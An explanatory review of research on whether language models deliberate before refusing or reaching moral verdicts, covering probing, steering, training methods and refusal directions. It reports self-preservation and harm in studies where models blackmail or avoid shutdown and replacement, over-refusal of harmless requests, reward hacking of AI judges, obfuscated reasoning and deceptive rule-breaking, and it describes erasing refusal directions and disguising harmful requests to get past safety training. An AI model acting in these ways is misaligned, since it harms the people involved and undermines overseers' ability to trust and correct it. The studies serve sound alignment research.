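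The main mistake people can make with this test is assuming that the model uses whatever a probe can read. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes one way to check, called amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the readable information and see whether the model's behavior changes. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) could read from models' activations whether a phrase raised a moral issue or another kind of issue, such as one of manners or prudence. Removing or swapping that information weakened the models' preference for the morally better act by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

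*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models trained to count objects, some activations affected the count even though probes could recover little about it from them. So a probe's failure to find an early verdict doesn't rule one out.

Steering gives more direct evidence of causes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two reasoning models would call an outside tool, such as a weather service. The decision they read from the activations before any reasoning matched the one they read at the end over 80% of the time. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite decision. The strongest push they tried flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of the push. Pushing along an unrelated direction flipped none. The early signal evidently reflects something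 that affects the decision, but it did not always match the outcome, which fits the starting-point hypothesis best.

However, steering doesn't show when the decision formed. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly rather than an earlier commitment.

Probes are also limited because a model's activations before it writes its first token are essentially the same every time it receives the same request. A probe of those activations therefore gives the same reading on every try, even if the model refuses on some and helps on others.

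### Holding the reasoning fixed or replacing it

To find out why those tries differ, Yamaguchi and colleagues had their models write five chains of thought, or traces, for each request, and then five final answers from each trace. They compared how much the answers varied overall and within a single trace.

Suppose we sample five answers from each of five traces and score a refusal as 0 and compliance as 1. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of answers that comply. If three traces always lead to compliance and two always lead to refusal, 15 of the 25 answers comply. The overall standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, while the standard deviation within each trace is 0. In this example, the verdict depends entirely on which trace the model wrote.

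Now suppose that every trace leads to three compliant answers and two refusals. The figure is still 0.49 overall, but it is also 0.49 within each trace. The trace doesn't determine whether the model complies or refuses, and the model in effect chooses when it starts its answer.

If all 25 answers are refusals, both figures are 0 and the test can't show whether the model decided before or during its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model may decide during its reasoning and still reach the same outcome each time, much as a pupil who does the same sum five times should get the same result.

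Real results usually fall between these cases, and a small gap between the two figures is weak evidence that the trace influenced the answer. Even if the trace had no influence and every answer had a 60% chance of complying, the average spread within a trace would be about 0.42 rather than 0.49, because five answers are a small sample. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a substantial drop in spread in all four of their models.

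Even the clearest version of this result doesn't show how the trace determined the verdict, which may have depended on a careful argument or just on a phrase in the opening sentence. The result also doesn't distinguish the reasoned-verdict hypothesis from the starting-point hypothesis. If a probe had already shown an inclination to refuse, the three compliant traces would look like cases where the reasoning overrode that inclination.

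Researchers can also replace a model's reasoning. Cox and colleagues took questions that their models had answered correctly and replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. But when they substituted misleading reasoning on one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, every model changed more than half of its answers. As the starting-point hypothesis predicts, these models could usually answer without their reasoning but followed bad reasoning when given it.

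Replacing part of a model's reasoning can mislead researchers if the new text is something the model would never write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which reasoning models often blackmail a man over his affair. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the models' reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves, or took from another model or context, barely changed the rate of blackmail. The effects were much larger when they had the model generate many continuations and kept one that expressed the same concern, and some of these insertions eliminated blackmail. A researcher who tested only the handwritten sentences might have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

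### Turning reasoning off or giving it more room

If a model gives the same verdict with its reasoning turned off, it did not need the written reasoning to reach that verdict, though it may still use the reasoning when it has it. If the verdict changes, the content of the reasoning may not be the cause, because any extra text gives the model more forward passes before it answers and changes its context.

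*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) controlled for the effect of extra text. In one scenario, the model plays Dana, who must report a hospital's average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's own. The model first either reasoned about what was at stake or used up to the same number of tokens to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. Across 114 scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the wrongful option a probability 35 percentage points lower after reasoning than after restating. Extra text alone cannot explain that difference.

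Verdicts can change for reasons unrelated to deliberation, so a test for deliberation needs a control. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt, with the verdict still first, changed 22.5%, so the first result may not be an effect of thinking first.

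Turning reasoning off can also put a reasoning model in a situation it seldom met in training. Reblitz-Richardson made GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, choose an option after an empty reasoning section. Only 69% of its choices matched the answers it gave when not forced, below the 80% minimum the study had set in advance. Such forced answers may not be the model's intuition. Limiting the length of reasoning raises a similar problem. OLMo-3, another open model in the study, finished reasoning within the limit on only 8% of runs, so its results mostly describe interrupted deliberation.

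### Changing the facts or the wording

Researchers could vary the facts and the wording of a request separately to see which one changes the model's verdict. Suppose a user asks for a quiz that asks a colleague for their first pet and their mother's maiden name. Researchers could keep the questions but make the quiz a game in which the whole office reads out invented answers, or they could keep the facts and rephrase the request. A verdict that changes with the wording probably comes from a learned association, while one that changes with the facts probably comes from an inference.

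A model can make that inference without writing it down, so researchers need to run the test both with and without written reasoning to learn much about deliberation. If the model distinguishes the office game from the attempted fraud only when it writes out its reasoning, the reasoning probably made the difference. If it does so just as well in its first sentence, it did not need to deliberate.

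A model's verdict on an edited dilemma can change for reasons other than the edit. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made trivial edits to the Reddit dilemmas, such as changing the weather, 7.5% of verdicts changed. But the same models also gave different verdicts on about 4 to 13% of dilemmas when the text was unchanged, so the edits may have had no effect. Retelling a dilemma from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3% of verdicts, well above that range. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited dilemmas and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. But a narrator's voice can convey remorse or self-doubt, which a sensible judge might take into account.

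The wording of the question can mislead researchers as well. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differed in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and presented them with and without the word "morally" at the end. Many of the activation patterns that had seemed to mark moral content responded mainly to that word. An experimenter who always asks whether something is "morally" wrong could therefore mistake the model's response to the wording for a response to the act.

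### Comparing stated reasons with measured causes

The last test is whether the reasons a model writes down affect its verdict. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival took precedence over ethics. Macar and colleagues removed such sentences and regenerated the rest of the reasoning until the idea no longer came back. This hardly changed the models' final decisions, whereas removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The stated motive of self-preservation therefore did little to cause the blackmail, even though it looks like the models' motive in the text.

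A model may also produce reasons to fit a decision that researchers have imposed. In an example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool it had was a volume control. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers steered it towards using a tool, it reasoned that the user must want the volume set to 100. Similar mismatches occur without steering. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some of the 13 models it examined gave moral justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

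Even in such cases, the reasoning may have affected the answer. In the usual test for inaccurate explanations, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether a model that switches to the hinted answer mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that at least 80% of explanations failed this check, across three models. When they replaced the failed explanations with dots, a good share of the answers changed, up to 60% in one setting. Those answers had depended on the explanations, even though the explanations left out the hint.

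Macar and colleagues traced how a hint can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of such a hint and gave it to the same model without the hint. The more of that reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The hint had worked partly by influencing small choices in the reasoning, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. A user's claim to be a fraud investigator could affect a refusal in the same way, by shaping the reasoning at each step without ever being mentioned.

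## How does training produce refusals and moral verdicts?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, and continues with training on people's preferences or on scores from an automatic judge. Any of these stages can teach the model a verdict, a reason for it, or both.

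### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of a moral verdict and the words of the argument for it in the same way. If a forum post calls a man selfish and then explains why, the model learns to write such verdicts and the kind of explanation that usually follows them. Pretraining doesn't check whether the explanation led the writer to the verdict. If Haidt is right that people mostly judge first and reason afterward, many of these explanations are post-hoc, and a model could become good at writing them without ever reasoning its way to a verdict.

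Base models also learn to refuse, to some extent. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Base LLMs refuse too*, 2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. Until then, many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training.

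ChatGPT conversations on the web may partly explain why the base models refuse requests, since two of the three came out after ChatGPT. Readers of the post added that developers now filter pretraining text and mix in text written by other models. But the training text for the third model, LLaMA 1, predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the requests, usually in short, blunt sentences. Pythia, which also has older training data, refused 13%. One reader suggested that assistants in ordinary writing often turn down harmful instructions, so a model that predicts an assistant's next words will sometimes predict a refusal, though presumably less often if the character is a henchman.

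Later studies found fewer refusals in base models and a sharp rise at the first step of post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests, while a version with supervised fine-tuning refused 99%. The developers of OLMo, an open model, publish its intermediate stages. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that OLMo's base version almost never refused, while every later stage refused nearly all harmful requests.

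Researchers disagree about whether post-training strengthens the base model's way of refusing or builds a new one. Kissane and colleagues concluded that it strengthens the existing one in Qwen and Gemma models, because the direction that controls refusal in the chat version also controlled refusal in the base version. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that the base version's direction had little effect in the chat version, in tests that included the same two models. Both results could be correct if post-training adds a new mechanism and leaves the old one in place.

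*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives the most detailed history, following OLMo-3 through 25 stages of training. The activation patterns that separate moral from neutral text formed early in pretraining, and post-training shifted them once without rebuilding them. The finished model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to the corresponding direction in the base model, where 1 would mean the same direction and chance could plausibly produce about half the observed value. OLMo-3 apparently learned to recognise moral matters from human writing, but learned when to refuse mostly in post-training.

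Developers can also deliberately add moral material to pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They then had each model choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned (contrary to its developers' intentions), such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% for a model also trained on synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of its training text, and 51% with documents about AI systems behaving badly. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The documents described both what the AI did and why it rejected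 the alternative, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the reasons.

Models can also take on the traits of human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that trained on 6,000 stories about people and then, as assistants, showed the traits of the characters who most resembled an assistant.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) adds refusals directly to the pretraining text by rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses and explains the harm. But a model can learn to attach an explanation to a refusal without learning when the explanation applies. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, a model whose pretraining included safety data, refused one harmless request by explaining that a Shakespearean style was inappropriate for a trip to Japan.

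### Preference training

In the classic form of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

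P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores. The probability is 50% if they are equal and about 88% if A scores two points more than B. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives a high probability to the choices the raters made.

The formula does not include the rater's reason for preferring a reply. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the request for a quiz about a colleague and prefers the one that refuses. The rater may have recognised the quiz questions as security questions, disliked the tone of the other reply, or clicked after a glance. In each case, the reward model receives only the preference for the refusal. Raters may not remember their own choices well either, since some fail to notice when a researcher swaps them. Preference training rewards verdicts, and it rewards the explanations within replies only to the extent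 that raters tend to like such explanations.

Some newer reward models, including those in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025), write an assessment before they give a score. But *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that such models often reach the correct verdict for incorrect reasons, because their developers train and test them on the verdict alone. An assistant that learns from such a model can also learn its mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports that a single model trained directly on an AI judge's scores learned to exploit the judge in every set-up the researchers tried.

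In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) try to explain why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared the next-token probabilities of a base Llama model and its chat version on harmful requests. On a standard measure of difference, the gap was about 1.8 at the start of the answer and fell to about 0.5 further on. They argue that this happens because the model generates text one token at a time. The first tokens influence everything after them, so training most strongly adjusts the parts of the model that produce them and has less effect on later tokens. They expect the same from supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same comparisons as RLHF but without a separate reward model.

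There may also be a simpler cause. Once an answer begins "I can't help with that", even a base model can roughly predict the rest, so there is less left to learn. In either case, training changes the words that state the verdict more than the words that give the reasons.

### From written principles to deliberative alignment

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, replaced most human judgments about harm with a model's judgments based on a list of written principles. The model answered a request, criticised its answer using one of the principles and revised it, and Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the revisions. A model then chose between pairs of answers according to the principles, and Anthropic trained the reward model on these choices instead of human ones.

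Reasons played a part in producing this training data, but the critiques themselves dropped out before the final training. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company objects that both RLHF and Constitutional AI use written standards only to label examples, so that the model has to work out the standards from the labels. It also objects that the models must answer at once. Its own method, deliberative alignment, teaches the model the text of the policy and how to reason about it:

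1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model many requests, each with the relevant part of the safety policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A judge model that can read the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what is left: the request, the chain of thought and the answer. The model now has to recall the policy instead of looking it up.
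4. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to more requests, and a judge with access to the policy scores the results.

OpenAI gives an example from o1, the first model it describes training this way. A user wants an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website. The model writes in its chain of thought that running such a site might be legal, but that hiding from the police suggests a crime. It then recalls the rule against facilitating wrongdoing and refuses. At least as written, this is deliberation, since the site's possible legality could have led to a different verdict.

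The supervised stage trains the model to reproduce both a reason and a verdict, while the reinforcement stage mainly rewards the verdict. Halstead and Westover, two outside writers who examined the method, say the judge doesn't see the chain of thought. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a researcher who used deliberative alignment to discourage deception describes the same choice. The team scored only what the model did, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that fools the grader. The chain of thought is then rewarded only through the answer that follows it, which favours reasoning that leads to better answers. But reasoning that merely accompanies a refusal the model would have given anyway receives the same reward.

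Training can change a model's chain of thought even when the judge sees only the final answer. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which researchers penalised models for mentioning a form of cheating in their answers. The models also stopped mentioning it in their chains of thought, even where it mattered to the task. Developers can also expose the reasoning to the judge by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. In those cases, training could have rewarded the model's reasons, though Anthropic had not meant it to.

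OpenAI changed the reinforcement stage for GPT-5 to address a problem with its earlier model o3. Training had taught o3 to decide whether to refuse, and that decision depended on what a request's wording suggested about the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance but refused a slightly blunter question asking for the same information.

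GPT-5 instead learned from a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is how helpful the final answer is and *s* is how well it follows the policy. For example, a dangerous answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0 would earn nothing, a curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 would earn 0.1, and a refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative might earn 0.6. The helpfulness score explicitly includes "well-reasoned refusals", so the reasons that users read do earn reward, but for being clear and useful. The judge cannot check whether those reasons caused the refusal.

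### What small models inherit from a larger model's reasoning

Many small reasoning models never go through this reinforcement stage. Their developers instead fine-tune them on text written by a larger model, which is called distillation. Two of the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested are a Llama model and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. R1 had gone through safety training with 106,000 labelled prompts, but DeepSeek documents no such training for the two distilled models.

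The students seem to have learned some of R1's associations along with its style. For certain requests, the opening sentence of the Llama student's reasoning determined whether it refused, even when the alternative openings meant nearly the same thing. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in the Qwen student. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students learned from R1 which openings go with refusal. If so, some of what looks like deliberation in these students is a learned association triggered by the opening sentence rather than directly by the request.

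Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small student models on safety reasoning from seven larger teacher models. Larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students. Students often reasoned like their teacher even when they went on to give an unsafe answer. When given the same request eight times, many students that had previously answered it unsafely gave safe answers on more than half of the tries.

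When the student gave unsafe answers, its activations and token probabilities were also closer to those of the model before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang infer that the unsafe behaviour survives from that earlier model. The evidence is a correlation, and answers that comply may resemble the earlier model's only because that model complied more often. Still, attacks succeeded about 28 to 35% less often, depending on the benchmark, when the researchers picked whichever of the eight answers was least similar to the earlier model's. A student can evidently learn to write out safety reasoning before it learns to act on it consistently.

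### Training on reasons or on demonstrations

Two reports from 2026 compare training on good behaviour alone with training that also explains it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from blackmailing, sabotaging research or framing people in fictional scenarios where this would serve the model's goals. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse.

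The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios with instructions that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but more often discussed its values and why it was declining. After training on these responses, the rate fell to about 3%. Results were similar when each condition had the same number of examples, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

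A third set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well as a much larger set of those scenarios. Before training, a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewriting, the misaligned rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the tone or the quality of the advice as well as the reasons, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons. "Reasons" here means the explanation a user can read, because the training examples contained no hidden chain of thought.

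Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from pretraining. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when the model faced a dramatic situation as an agent, it fell back on how AIs behave in stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more cleanly in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the same verdicts can teach different values. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

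Li and colleagues then tried this on scenarios in which an email agent learns that its company may replace it, and the agent could do harm to prevent that. They compared their method with the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. The table gives the share of misaligned behaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with a chain of thought, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
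| Documents that explain the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The comparison leaves out the reinforcement stage, so it provides little evidence about OpenAI's full method. With much more data, training on the examples with a chain of thought also caught up on Qwen3-32B.

In a further experiment, models learned the same five rules either bare, with many detailed subrules, or with explanations of their purpose. Models that learned the bare rules sometimes twisted them to justify a harmful act, in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. Both additions also reduced misaligned behaviour overall. Anthropic produced one of these reports and supported the other, and its constitution already favours explained values over bare rules, so replications by other companies would be valuable.

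### Can deliberation become a habit?

A nurse who has often thought through what consent requires may come to see at once that a request is improper. A model could change in a similar way, but only during training, because an ordinary conversation doesn't change its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many chains of thought, and training strengthens whatever led to reward, including the first few words. If requests about stolen credit cards always end in refusal, the model might learn to begin with words that already commit it to refusing, so that the reasoning after them has little effect on the answer.

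Some indirect evidence suggests that long deliberation isn't needed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which training on short, simple reasoning made models about as safe as training on longer reasoning. In Li and colleagues' work, models that learned the reasons by reading the explanatory documents and then trained on examples without any chain of thought did better than models that trained on examples with one.

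Training a model's explanations can also change how it deliberates. After Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to give ethical advice, its written reasoning in the blackmail scenario changed. In the sample they print, the model lists five options, rejects blackmail as a violation of someone's privacy and accepts its own shutdown.

Further training can weaken what a model has learned this way. Apollo Research studied deliberative alignment as a way to stop models from secretly breaking rules, and it worked well but not completely. The Decoder reports that when researchers trained such a model further for performance alone, it acted deceptively more often and referred to its policy less. Refusals can weaken even when the new training data is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), compliance with harmful requests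 rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. Probes could still identify harmful requests from the models' activations, so the models had become less likely to refuse these requests even though they could still distinguish them from harmless ones.

None of these experiments directly tests whether practised reasoning becomes intuition. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's answers with reasoning turned off, before and after deliberative training. If practised reasoning becomes intuition, those answers should improve.

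## What happens inside a model that refuses without writing any reasoning?

When a chat model refuses in its opening words, everything that led to the refusal happened in its activations. Some researchers look for directions, which are lines in activation space along which one concept varies, and test whether pushing the activations along a direction changes what the model does. Others trace how the concepts a model represents influence one another to produce a particular word. Tracing takes far more work, but it can reveal intermediate steps that a single direction would not show.

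### How researchers find a direction

An activation is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. To find a direction for harmful requests, researchers run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other:

*r* = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

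They then divide *r* by its length to get *v*, which points the same way but has length 1. To score a new request with activation *h*, they project it onto *v*, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

score = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + …

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the average activation is (1, 1) on harmless requests and (4, 5) on harmful ones. Then *r* is (3, 4), its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The harmless average scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the harmful average scores 2.4 + 4 = 6.4. If the request for a quiz about a colleague's first pet has the activation (3, 2), it scores 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4, slightly closer to the harmless average.

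A request with the activation (5, 0.5) also scores 3.4, because it differs from the quiz request only at right angles to *v*, and such differences don't affect the score. Steering changes the score by adding a multiple of *v* to the activation. Adding three times *v* to the quiz request's activation moves it to (4.8, 4.4), which scores 6.4, the same as the average harmful request. Researchers can also remove each activation's component along *v*, so that every request scores zero.

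Like a probe, the subtraction can pick up something that merely accompanies harmful requests, such as talk of weapons. A more basic problem is that a chat model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so *r* may represent "this is harmful", "I should refuse" or a mixture of both.

### From one refusal direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found one direction in each that largely controlled refusal. Erasing that direction made the models answer most harmful requests they would normally have refused, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

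One of the steered models refused to list three health benefits of yoga, explaining that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful" because some poses strain the body. The researchers had caused this refusal by changing the model's activations, so the explanation was post-hoc. In the choice-blindness experiments, people gave about equally plausible-sounding reasons for moral opinions they had never held.

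Fast refusals are not necessarily simple reactions. A single direction could control refusal even if a complicated process decides when to activate it. Removing that direction would stop the refusals whatever the process detected, just as cutting the wire to a burglar alarm's siren silences it whatever the sensors detect.

Later work found that refusal depends on more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by trial and adjustment instead of subtracting averages, and found cones of directions that control refusal. In the two-number example, suppose pushing activations along either (1, 0) or (0, 1) makes refusal more likely. If every mixture of the two has the same effect, as long as neither part is negative, the directions that control refusal fill a wedge. A cone is the same idea in more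 dimensions.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected when the others are changed, and found several. They concluded that more than one mechanism produces refusals. They also showed that the subtraction method picks up more than refusal. Erasing a direction found by subtraction lowered models' scores on a test of truthful answers, and erasing one found by their own method lowered them about 40% less on average.

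Models also refuse for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found directions for 11 sets of requests in three chat models. Some sets contained requests that should be refused for safety. Others contained questions that were too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treated the model as a person. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0.

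Yet pushing the activations along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Joad and colleagues' explanation is that all kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, and that particular topics and styles also involve more specialised ones.

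Erasing the safety direction removed most refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the sets unrelated to safety. So when a model declines to summarise a file it cannot open, it is probably relying partly on something other than what makes it refuse to help with identity theft.

### Registering harm without refusing

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model accepts or harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues used both in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They compared the model's activations at the end of the user's request with those just before the reply began.

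When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before the reply they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations thus reflected harmfulness at the end of the request and the coming decision just before the reply. This suggests that the model refuses some harmless requests even though its activations represent them as harmless, perhaps because the wording triggers a learned association with refusal.

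Zhao and colleagues then tested whether their harmfulness direction was just another refusal direction. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". It normally answered "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction represents something other than refusal, because a direction that only made the model more likely to refuse should not have produced "Certainly".

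The same test provides weaker evidence about the refusal direction. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also common in refusals, so steering towards refusal could produce it whether or not the judgment of harm changed. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether the direction controlled declining to answer or only the use of refusal words. The researchers replied that it mostly seemed to trigger the words, and that it was an open question whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

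They also report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests weakened its refusals but hardly changed its harmfulness signal. Like the models that became less safe after training on harmless data, it could still distinguish harmful requests.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to the text of the reply. They found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five families of models, though only in some layers. In one Llama model, the two directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and separated in later ones. When people disguised harmful requests to get past a model's safety training, some disguises weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, while others weakened the harmfulness signal or both. Even when the harmfulness signal was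 weak for the request, it often rose while the model was writing the harmful answer, but by then the model had usually committed to answering.

Chua and colleagues also trained models to make the two signals rise together. For the Llama model, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 43% to 9%, and refusals on a set of harmless requests fell from 11% to 3.5%. A copy trained on the same data without this link had an attack success rate of 16% and refused 24% of the harmless requests. Linking the signals evidently used something the model already represented. The benefit was smallest for disguised requests that had produced little sign of harm before this training, whose success rate fell only from 35% to 29%.

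A model can therefore register harm and still not refuse, so its fast moral verdicts have at least two parts that can fail separately. If the harmfulness signal is missing, the model has missed something about the request. If the signal is strong but the model complies, the fault is in the connection between recognising harm and acting on it. The patients with frontal damage in the research that Haidt cites were a little like this second case, since they could discuss moral dilemmas normally but made disastrous decisions.

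### Directions for different moral concerns

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop, holds that people's moral intuitions draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Other psychologists think perceived harm underlies all of them.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five concerns in the activations of seven base models and seven chat versions. They used short scenarios about each concern to find its direction by subtraction, as in the two-number example. They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing the models the labels.

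The scores separated the posts in line with the human labels. The directions for the five concerns were distinct and appeared in the base models, and post-training changed them only in some respects. Steering the models along these directions shifted their moral answers predictably. Yu and colleagues see this as support for the view that morality involves several concerns, not just harm. But the models learned from what people write, so the result may reflect how people talk about morality more than how they reach their verdicts.

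The steering result is compatible with the finding by Liga and colleagues that removing moral information from activations usually had little effect on models' preferences. Removal tests how much a model normally depends on a signal, while steering tests whether adding a strong signal can change its verdict. A model could respond to a strong loyalty signal and still make little use of it in ordinary moral questions.

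*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual neurons, the single units of the model, instead. It used a tool that lists the neurons most active on a prompt and describes what each responds to. Across 54 moral prompts, only about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The first of these typically came third in the list on trolley problems and ninth on other dilemmas and role-play. Some of the most active neurons responded to details of the setting, such as levers.

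This could mean that the model reacts more to the setting of a dilemma than to what is at stake. But Dasdan and colleagues did not change any activations, and they caution that a small share of ethics-related neurons doesn't show that ethics has a small influence. A neuron that responds to the number of people in danger may strongly affect a moral verdict even if its description doesn't mention ethics.

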